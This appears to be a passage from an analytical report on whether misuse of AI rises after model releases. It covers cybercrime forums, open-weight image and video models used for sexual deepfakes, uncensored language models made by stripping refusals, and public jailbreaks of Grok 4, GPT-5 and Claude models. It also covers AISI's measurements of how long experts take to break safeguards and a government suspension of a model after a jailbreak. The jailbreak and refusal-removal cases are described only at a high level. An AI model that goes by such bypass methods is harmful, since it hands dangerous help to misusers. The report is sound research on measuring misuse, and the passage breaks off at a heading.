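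The number of advertised services overstates the number of different tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a 2023 study of 212 services that relied on only eight underlying systems. In tests, some of the services did produce malicious code and phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or other information. Another study, of 160 forum threads, found that people mostly discussed mainstream chatbots and ways round their safeguards, and that few had successfully adopted chatbots custom-made for crime.

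Hughes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a much larger collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. They found plenty of interest in generative AI but little disruption of cybercrime. Skilled people used it for routine programming, much as they had previously used reference sheets and copied code. Beginners found it less useful than the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. The researchers also found encouraging signs that the safeguards on mainstream models were limiting harm.

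AI had more effect on activities that criminals had already largely automated, including social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. These depend on producing large amounts of plausible text cheaply, so a better language model helps immediately. Breaking into a computer network involves many tasks besides writing text.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that unrestricted chatbots are overrated as hacking teachers because newcomers join hacking forums partly for friends and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot doesn't replace. This may be less true of people who only want money, like those who sent AI-generated stories to the magazine Clarkesworld.

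### Claims that attacks rose after ChatGPT

Several kinds of evidence go beyond forum discussions, but most come from organisations that don't publish their data. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present criminals' small experiments as a major phenomenon.

A security company that reports a surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release is usually counting the messages its own products caught. That number can rise because criminals sent more, the company gained customers, or its software improved. Even a real rise in phishing doesn't show that a language model wrote the messages, since criminals could already send millions of copies of a template. To attribute the rise to ChatGPT, the company would need the number of messages per protected mailbox, the trend before November 2022, and a way to tell which messages a model had written. The last is difficult,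 as Stack Overflow's experience with detectors shows.

Hughes and colleagues mention another study, which found that reports of cryptocurrency scams and of internet addresses involved in abuse both increased after ChatGPT's release. But scam reports could also have risen because more people were buying cryptocurrency, and internet addresses can be used for abuse without AI.

Like the yearly totals from child-protection hotlines, yearly crime figures are too coarse to show a wave. Sundriyal and colleagues cite figures showing that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The count also depends on victims realising that the fraudster had used AI.

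### Confirmed use in the developers' own reports

AI companies can see the requests that users send to their hosted models, so their threat reports are the most direct evidence of misuse. These reports show use much more reliably than a mention of "WormGPT" on a forum does. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, reported that cyber-espionage groups had used coding assistants. Hughes and colleagues write that the groups used AI to run existing open-source tools on a larger scale and didn't invent new methods. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of the attempts failed.

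Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that evidence of AI in real cyberattacks had grown, citing security analyses by AI companies. They also found that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it was remained limited. This supports the view that such misuse happens and may be increasing, but doesn't show whether the increase is smooth or comes in bursts.

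The dates of the companies' reports don't show whether misuse rises after a model release. A company may investigate a group for months before it publishes anything, and may then describe several cases at once. Cases could also appear to cluster after a release because the company was watching its new model more closely. A proper test would need to know when each banned account first misused a model and how many accounts the company monitored in each period. A researcher could then calculate confirmed misuse per monitored account for the weeks before and after each release.

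### Why a wave of crime could go unnoticed

A phishing email goes to one person's inbox, so outsiders see only the messages that someone catches or reports. A wave of fraudulent emails could therefore be larger than the surge of pictures that Grok posted publicly, yet leave much less public evidence.

Crime also requires more steps than making a picture. For fraud, the product of the four factors has to be multiplied by the chance that a generated message leads to a theft. Someone has to receive the message, believe it and pay, and the criminal has to collect the money without getting caught. Hughes and colleagues identify administration, customer management and cashing out as major obstacles to the growth of cybercrime businesses. If a gang can handle payments from only 20 victims a week, sending ten times as many emails won't produce ten times as many thefts, so a large wave of messages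 could occur with little increase in losses.

Reporting delays flatten whatever wave remains. Suppose a type of fraud normally has 100 victims a week, and a new model doubles that number for one week. If victims report the crime evenly over the next ten weeks, the extra 100 reports raise the weekly count from 100 to 110, which could easily pass for normal variation.

Small samples make this worse. Dread's 29 mentions of AI a month are about seven a week. If mentions occurred independently and at random, about one week a year would have 13 or more by chance. A release that doubled mentions for one week would be almost impossible to distinguish from that. In reality, one post often prompts several replies, so chance clusters should be even more common.

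The failure to find a wave therefore means different things in different studies. Hughes and colleagues used a huge collection to study whether AI had transformed cybercrime. Their findings are good evidence against a large, lasting change up to the time of their study, but they didn't set out to test whether attacks rose for a week or two after each release. Sundriyal and colleagues could have detected a very large burst of talk in the busiest communities, but not a modest one, and their data can't directly show a burst of crime.

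Both studies also came too early to measure what happened after companies released models with stronger hacking abilities later in 2026. Sundriyal and colleagues' data end in January 2026, and Hughes and colleagues published in March. Earlier models mainly helped with text and routine code, so their limited effect on hacking is a poor guide to the effect of models that can carry out more of an attack themselves. Security researchers use decoy servers to record attempted break-ins, and daily counts from these servers would be a better way to look for a rise than waiting for victims to come forward. Researchers could see whether attacks had increased within days of a release, though not which attackers had used the new model.

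## Open-weight and leaked models: what repositories and forums record

Companies that run hosted models can search their own logs for misuse. The developer of an open-weight model has no such logs, because people run it on their own computers. Users still leave records when they upload altered copies to sites such as Hugging Face, which also count downloads, and when they post results or ask for help on forums.

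### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

The start-up Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*), four months after OpenAI launched DALL-E 2. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* by Kamachee and colleagues, both models could turn a short description into a nearly photorealistic picture, but OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers behind several layers of filters. The researchers know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images.

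Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. Anyone who downloaded the model could turn the filter off. The training data included a substantial amount of pornography, so the model could then produce sexual images without retraining.

The abuse began before the official launch, because somebody had leaked the model on the forum 4chan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the resulting fake pornography of celebrities to 17 August. Mind Matters (2022) quotes a TechCrunch article of 24 August reporting several 4chan threads of such pictures. A researcher who started counting at the official launch on 22 August would include the abuse that followed the leak in the baseline and underestimate the excess.

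The comparison with DALL-E 2 can't show how much of the difference came from open weights, because the two models also had different training data and OpenAI checked who was using its model. Still, OpenAI's checks and filters worked only because it ran the model itself.

### Why personalisation mattered as much as the model

Early misuse of Stable Diffusion focused on celebrities. That changed after September 2022, when researchers released DreamBooth, a technique that uses three to five photographs to teach an image model what a particular person looks like. Other techniques let people alter part of an existing picture, and hobbyists built simpler interfaces for these techniques. Kamachee and colleagues argue that these developments together put anyone with a few photographs online at risk.

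Of the four factors, DreamBooth mainly raised the chance that an attempt would succeed. In August, someone who wanted a fake picture of a classmate would usually have failed, because the model hadn't been trained on pictures of the classmate. A month or two later, the same person could succeed by using DreamBooth with the same model.

Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth together enabled the later abuse of private people, so it makes little sense to assign each a share. DreamBooth needed a model that people could retrain, and without something like DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion couldn't depict people who weren't in its training data. This complicates studies of the model's release, which would look for a wave of misuse in late August, when many would-be misusers couldn't yet do what they wanted.

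The available counts are too coarse to show when abuse of private people began to rise sharply. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company ActiveFence that forum threads about making intimate images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. They also cite a finding by the research company Graphika that 34 providers of such images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. The first figure compares whole years, and the second covers one month with no earlier figure for comparison.

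### The filtered version that few people modified

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained on data filtered to remove adult images. Many users complained that the model was poor at generating sexual content, celebrities and artists' styles. Stability AI apparently resumed training on sexual images for Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023.

Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai, a site where people share altered image and video models. They give the number tagged as sexual and the ratio of sexual to other versions. The number of other versions below is calculated from those two figures.

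| Base model | First released | Sexual versions | Other versions | Sexual versions per other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | About 76,000 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | About 900 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 19,015 | About 28,000 | 0.69 |

The 2.x models have 99.5% fewer sexual versions than the 1.x models, but they also have about 99% fewer versions of every other kind. Few people wanted to modify them for any purpose. The ratio of sexual versions to other versions fell by about 60%, a smaller but still large drop.

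Neither percentage isolates the effect of the filtering. The 60% is too low if the filtering itself drove people away, including some who wanted a model for both sexual and ordinary pictures. If people avoided the 2.x models for other reasons, the 99.5% is too high. The Decoder notes, for instance, that users had to learn new ways of writing prompts.

The 2.x models may also have had little effect on the total amount of abuse, because people who wanted sexual images could keep using the 1.x models. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, also pointed out that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it, and he expected the community to add what it wanted.

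### Wan, February 2025

The Chinese technology company Alibaba announced its video model Wan 2.1 on 26 February 2025 (Alibaba, 2025), but 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* dates the release to the day before. Within about 24 hours of the release, hobbyists had modified the model to make pornography and posted at least two versions on Civitai. People had downloaded each version hundreds of times and shared dozens of videos.

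AI pornography doesn't have to show a real person, so most of that activity wasn't necessarily abuse. But 404 Media also looked at a Telegram channel for non-consensual sexual images, where users were already praising Wan and sharing a video made with it.

Such a quick response suggests a shared trigger. An existing community was waiting for a better model and had the skills to alter it on the first day. One member of the Telegram channel compared Wan with Hunyuan, an open-weight video model that the Chinese company Tencent had released in December. Wan videos that people would otherwise have made with Hunyuan don't count towards the excess.

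Wan was still widely used for sexual content that autumn, when Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models. On Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, so its users there were hardly more likely than average to make sexual videos. On Reddit, its share was 40% in sexual communities and 16% in general ones. Stability AI's older Stable Video Diffusion had a larger share in the sexual communities, at 46%. These are shares of search results, and the researchers use sexual content as a stand-in for non-consensual content, which their method can't identify.

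### The LLaMA leak

Leaked language models have left less evidence of this kind. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in late February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a copy was circulating on 4chan. Hobbyists soon got the smaller versions running on laptops and began retraining them as chatbots.

LLaMA had no refusal training for misusers to remove. But any spam or fraudulent messages they wrote with it would have looked much like the output of ChatGPT, which had been free to use for three months. Unlike some pictures, a short email usually contains no traces of the model that made it.

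The leak's effect also became impossible to separate from that of Meta's own decisions after July 2023, when the company published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. People have since made many uncensored versions of Llama models, and they could have done so without the leak.

### An automated tool and a jump in uncensored models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts the language models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately modified to remove refusals. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 originals. Others made 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 for each original.

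These totals are approximate. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted 17,727 candidate pages and rejected about 30% of them, and nobody compared its decisions with human judgements. Two pages can also contain the same model.

Until November 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. That month, a programmer released a tool that made the process almost automatic. Uploads of original versions with refusals removed rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half, so the trigger was a tool rather than a new model.

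In November, the tool's first month, people used it for 132 originals, or 55.5% of that month's output, which implies that about 106 came from other methods. That is slightly more than the earlier average of 89, so the tool doesn't seem to have simply replaced the older methods. It also suggests that output was already growing before the tool appeared. Measured from 106 instead of 89, the rise to 338 is about threefold rather than nearly fourfold.

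Many new people took part, as the number of accounts that had published an original grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Users of the tool uploaded an average of 4.6 originals each, and one account applied it to 72 model families in 79 days. There was no sign of a decline by early March 2026, when the data end, so the pattern so far is a sustained increase rather than a wave.

The base models that people modify also changed. The share of new uploads built on models from Chinese developers, mostly Alibaba's Qwen family, rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability. New base models can therefore change which models people modify without causing a sudden rise in the number of modified models.

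### A few accounts make most of the copies

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone made 36%. The originals came from a wider group. About 61% of their makers uploaded just one, although 22 accounts produced 31% of the originals.

The copying accounts work somewhat like a conversion service. The largest takes requests from the public, and another of the three mostly converts ordinary models, with some uncensored ones among them. A sudden rise in copies could therefore come from one person improving a script or buying more storage, even if nobody else's behaviour had changed.

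Copying makes the models harder to remove. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three accounts, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain elsewhere.

### Uploads, downloads and actual use

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classified 25% of them, including tools for hacking and fraud, as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes.

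New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, and coincided with improvements to a service that made models much easier to install. Developers seem to have cared more about convenience than about the number of uncensored models available, since they needed only one that worked. Thirty percent of the applications used a single family of models.

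In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of criminal use. They identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing which models and training data each one came from. They then tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored, so probably fewer than 3.5% of the 11,598 were misidentified.

Their total is more than three times the number of originals in the later study by 10a Labs, partly because they also counted compressed copies and models whose developers had never added safeguards. The most downloaded model, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral AI. People download it for many reasons, so its download count doesn't show how much abuse occurred.

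Lin and colleagues found far fewer models in actual services. They examined 188 AI websites and found 52 that used uncensored models, which came from 98 open-weight models, less than 1% of the number they had identified on Hugging Face. The services offered sexual role-play, unrestricted chat, hacking help and malicious code. On three underground forums, the researchers found only 32 listings related to uncensored models, though experienced users there were teaching newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and similar products.

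The various counts can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with abuse, and each misses some of it:

| Count | Why it could rise without more abuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | One account converts models in bulk | People who keep using an old model |
| Downloads | Ordinary users want the model, or software fetches it repeatedly | Copies that people pass on privately |
| Applications | Programmers publish projects that nobody uses | Private programs |
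| Abusive items on forums | A popular contributor moves there from another site | Whatever people keep or send privately |

Only the last of these is a count of the abuse itself. A model labeled "uncensored" may not comply with every unsafe request. 10a Labs cites a study in which such models complied with 74.1% of them.

### How quickly people lose interest in a base model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) tracked how many fine-tuned versions people uploaded in each month after a base model's release. Uploads typically surged early and then went through a long decline, although some models became popular only after several months.

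The researchers borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations:

**c(t) = e^(λ·Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1**

Here c(t) is the total number of fine-tuned versions t months after the release. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A larger μ delays the rise, a larger σ spreads it over more time, and λ sets the eventual total, e^λ − 1. If λ is 5, the model will end up with about 147 fine-tuned versions.

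The formula always levels off eventually, so its good fit for most models can't prove that interest in them will end. It also fits some models very poorly. A few fits gave λ values above 100,000, which would mean more fine-tuned versions than there are atoms in the universe. Bhandari and colleagues attribute such results to sudden jumps and unusual patterns that the formula can't describe.

Their download forecast also deserves caution, because fitting a curve to an early burst can greatly exaggerate later downloads. They used the first 20 days of data for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to predict 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. That would average 17 million a day, not far below the 19 million total that Lin and colleagues reported for Mistral-7B-v0.1.

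Of the 4,121 base models, 52 (1.26%) accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned versions, so most releases attract very little modification of any kind. The share of all open-weight releases that led to a misuse wave is probably tiny, but that figure would average a few famous models with thousands that hardly anyone used.

All of this concerns fine-tuning in general, most of which is harmless. Misusers may have less reason to move to each new base model than, for example, developers of medical chatbots, since a model from 2023 may be good enough for making fake nudes.

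### Old models on 4chan in 2026

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected posts from one 4chan board for 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. It identified 24,105 sexual images and videos made with AI, or about 590 a day.

The researchers used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. Stable Diffusion models, including XL, accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images, two and a half years or more after their release. Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. The detector couldn't reliably identify the model behind photographs in which only the clothing had changed, so they left those out.

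The total may include pictures of people who don't exist, because Cui and colleagues assumed that sexual material on the board showed real people, since that is the board's main purpose. They also treated every video as abusive after checking 200. They concluded that 55.8% of the items showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. But some of that research covered Mr. Deepfakes, which allowed only celebrities, so the change is probably smaller than it looks.

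Grok produced far more. At the average rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for the Grok surge, it made 590 sexualised images in about three minutes. That estimate includes images of people in swimwear, whereas the 4chan images were explicit, and one board accounts for only a small part of the abuse with open-weight models. Still, the gap suggests how much misuse can increase when a tool needs no downloads or skill and already has a mass audience.

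On 4chan, 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items produced 20.7% of the material, and the top ten alone produced about 13.5%. About 91% of all posts on the board were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the other items came from thousands of people or from a few dozen.

Requests for images peaked when the most active of these accounts opened new threads. Cui and colleagues conclude that the account's presence drove the requests. Its owner may also have opened threads when they expected many requests, but in either case the peaks had more to do with one person's schedule than with a new model. At least 17 of the 61 accounts also gave others technical advice, which could lead more people to imitate the abuse long after a release.

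### How a shortage of producers can hide a wave

Many more people ask for these images than know how to make them. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and matched 22.6% of them to an image or video in the same thread. *It Takes a Forum*, by Medeiros and colleagues, examined a different 4chan board and found that only 62 of 17,702 image requests (0.4%) were fulfilled.

The boards may differ that much, but the studies also used different methods. Cui and colleagues used face recognition to look for the same person anywhere in the thread. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies that their software recognised as sharing something, without looking at the images. They would have missed a picture that somebody posted without replying to the request.

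Even at 22.6%, most requests went unanswered. If a new model doubled the number of requests while the same few people kept answering them at the same pace, the number of abusive images would hardly change. Counting requests would then show a large wave that counting images would miss. If a new model instead let those few people work twice as fast, the number of images could rise without any increase in requests.

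Some people who can't get an image from others learn to make their own. Medeiros and colleagues followed 71 named users who began posting images after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who taught. The study has no comparison group, so the lessons may have led these users to produce images, or users who already intended to produce them may have sought out teachers.

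### A burst after a ban

In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions on 4chan of models, guides and other resources rose briefly in July and August. They suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai.

The timing is weak evidence for this. The data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they don't show how common mentions were before the ban. They also cover only 22 days of June, so July would have had 41% more mentions than June even if the daily rate had stayed the same. Other events could also have contributed to the rise. Grok accounted for almost 13% of the mentions of particular models, and xAI introduced its Spicy Mode that August.

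There is better evidence that people rushed to save the banned models. Kamachee and colleagues cite 404 Media reporting that a coordinated group archived more than 5,000 of them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues later examined 1,451 sexual models that 4chan users had shared. Nearly all were on one archive site, and 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once.

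A removal can cause a burst of uploads, just as a release can, because people re-upload existing models to save them. Those uploads make future abuse easier but don't add new abilities, so counting them as new models would overstate growth. A before-and-after study of open-weight models should include the dates of major bans as well as releases.

### Repeated waves can become a lasting level

Open weights seem to produce both an early burst of misuse and a lasting increase, but the evidence for the lasting increase is stronger. Reporters saw people misuse Stable Diffusion and modify Wan for pornography within days of release, but nobody counted the abuse often enough to tell whether it peaked or later fell. The 4chan data show that people were still abusing both models in 2026.

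When models are released often, their misuse waves can also overlap and look like a steady level of misuse. Suppose each new model leads to 1,000 abusive images in its first month, and the number falls by 40% every month after that. With a release every six months, the monthly total swings between about 1,050 and 80. With a release every month, the total settles at 2,500, even though each release causes a wave.

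This invented example assumes that each model adds new abuse. If the same people move from one model to the next, as some apparently did from Hunyuan to Wan, the total could stay flat no matter how often developers release new models. It also assumes that people abandon each model at a steady rate, but Stable Diffusion's long use on 4chan suggests that some people never stop using a model.

Researchers could already count model uploads by day, because Hugging Face shows each upload date, though the count would miss models that have since been deleted. The site's public download counter gives only a running total, but Bhandari and colleagues began saving it daily in September 2024, five months before Wan's release. If they continued, their records could show whether daily downloads of Wan fell after the first few weeks, but not what people made with it.

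## Jailbreak tests in the first days after a release

Some people start trying to break a prominent new model's safeguards on the day it appears, and they often publish the results. Dataconomy (2025) reported that, over about a year and a half, one pseudonymous person had broken nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days. That person posted the latest jailbreak publicly, even though this probably hurt its chances in a competition that took private submissions.

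Public jailbreak tests have more precise dates than most crime records because testers want credit for being early. Like reporters' tests of image and video tools, these tests show that a safeguard can fail, but not how much misuse followed.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI systems, broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4 two days after its release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*. Its researchers got the model to give instructions for making a petrol bomb in 67% of attempts, an illegal drug in 50% and toxins in 30%. They had chosen these goals by hand from an earlier research paper, so the rates don't apply to illegal requests in general. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 67% could come from as few as three.

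OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. At least three companies that sell security products or services, NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, said they had jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Success again meant getting instructions for a weapon such as a petrol bomb. People can find those instructions without a chatbot, so the tests are better evidence that GPT-5's refusals could fail than that it gave anyone a dangerous new ability.

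SPLX also ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and gave it a safety score of 13.6%, where higher is better. The score rose to 57.1% when SPLX added a basic system prompt, which is standing instructions that a business can put before its users' messages. The second score may be closer to what a customer of a carefully built product would encounter.

Testers spent 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5 before its release. The public could match that on the first day if 2,500 people each spent two hours trying to break the model.

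Testers with a commercial interest also choose which results to announce. AIM Intelligence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) is a press release from an AI safety company in Seoul. The company said it had obtained instructions for biological and chemical weapons soon after the model's release in February. If correct, these would be much more serious than instructions for a petrol bomb, but most readers could not tell whether they contained a critical mistake. A company that had spent a week failing to break the model would also have had little reason to issue a press release.

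The record for the launches of late 2026 is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with much stronger protections against harmful hacking because it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It is uncertain whether outsiders broke it as quickly as they broke GPT-5. A lack of published jailbreaks would not prove that the protections held, because a tester who reports a jailbreak privately may never publish it.

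### How long experts need

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no security product to sell, pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. They had found one in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The effort a jailbreak takes is therefore a more useful measure than whether one exists.

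AISI's experts took 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. They could reuse a public attack on the first model but had to develop a new one for the second.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends heavily on the subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, described one model that took his team at AISI about five hours to break for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Davies points out that a company's safety report and social media can give opposite impressions of the same launch, because the company may have put most of its effort into blocking help with biological weapons, while people online post toxic outputs that it guarded against much less.

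| What AISI compared | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, different subjects | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (narrow biological category) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies attributes the progress more to targeted investment by companies, such as in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, than to models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This weak correlation doesn't prove that investment explains the rest, but AISI's researchers have some direct knowledge of what the companies changed because AISI has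 worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks.

These times are rough, as Davies acknowledges, and one lucky idea could shorten a search by hours. They also measure how long experts take to find a jailbreak. A beginner would usually take much longer to find a new one but could copy a published one in minutes, so a model can become much easier to break once somebody posts a working method.

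More recent results are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company at first limited to vetted partners at the US government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Penligent, a security vendor, writes that AISI reported universal jailbreaks for long hacking tasks and that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated them. Under one automated attack, the model scored 83.0% on a set of hacking tasks with OpenAI's blocking disabled. In OpenAI's own test, the attack scored 10.0% before additional mitigations and 0% afterwards. The drop from 83% suggests that much of the protection came from systems around the model. The 0% applies only to that attack, and none of these scores can extend the earlier trend, which was measured in hours.

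### Why launch exposes failures that testing missed

People can find more failures after launch even if the safeguard is no worse, because the public uses the model far more than the developer tested it. Suppose a harmful failure occurs once in a million uses, and each use is independent. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01). If the public then uses the model 100 million times, the failure should occur about 100 times. The developer would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it before launch.

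The example treats all uses as equally risky, but some requests are much more likely than others to get round a safeguard. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to use a small collection of requests to forecast how dangerous the worst request in a large collection would be.

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so Jones and colleagues measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it contains the harmful behaviour. A request that fails 100 times in a row might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Looking only at whether each test succeeded would not distinguish that request from one that never works.

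They found that the probability for the worst request, p, rises predictably with the number of different requests, n. The relationship is roughly

**−ln p = C·n^(−k)**

where C and k are positive constants that researchers estimate from the most dangerous requests in the small collection. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks and p rises towards 1.

In the following invented example, a developer measures the first two rows and uses the formula to forecast the others.

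| Different requests | Chance that the worst one works on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

Of 100,000 requests, the one most likely to succeed still fails about 98% of the time. But someone who sends it 50 times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The risk can also be high when no single request is especially likely to succeed. If 100,000 requests each have a 0.01% chance of working, about ten will succeed.

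To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer to each request, which takes less computation than collecting thousands of responses but misses other harmful answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to show a developer that a problem is likely, but if the forecast is 1%, the true probability could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

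The study covered increases of at most a thousandfold, whereas a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. It also assumed that requests after launch would resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their approach after each refusal and copy what has worked for others. The forecasts could therefore easily be too low when many determined people attack a model. Both differences help explain how outsiders found problems in GPT-5 within a day despite the earlier red-teaming.

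After a launch, developers could also use the method to track the highest elicitation probability they have seen so far and estimate how much more people could use the model before a serious failure became likely. This would work best for ordinary use, which changes more slowly than attackers' methods.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government responded to a jailbreak by effectively taking a commercial model offline. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

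Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
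| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a stricter filter |

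The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order was a new use of export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously treated remote use of software as outside those controls if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

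### The government's and Anthropic's accounts

The government's main complaint was that Anthropic had refused to act. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

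Anthropic's source told Axios that the 1 p.m. call mentioned a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order was no more specific and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all releases of leading models.

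Officials and Anthropic agreed that somebody had bypassed a safeguard but disagreed about how much that mattered. Officials said the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

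That comparison is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little new, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have produced with more effort. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published an equally detailed opposing case, so outsiders can't check whether it had evidence of anything worse.

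Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, was incomplete. It described a demonstration in which the model identified minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't mention the working demonstration code until 30 June.

Relations between the company and the administration were already poor after a dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites sources who said that personality clashes and the speed of the technology had led officials to use a crude measure hastily. If so, the suspension is weak evidence of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government will act.

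### What the stricter filter changed

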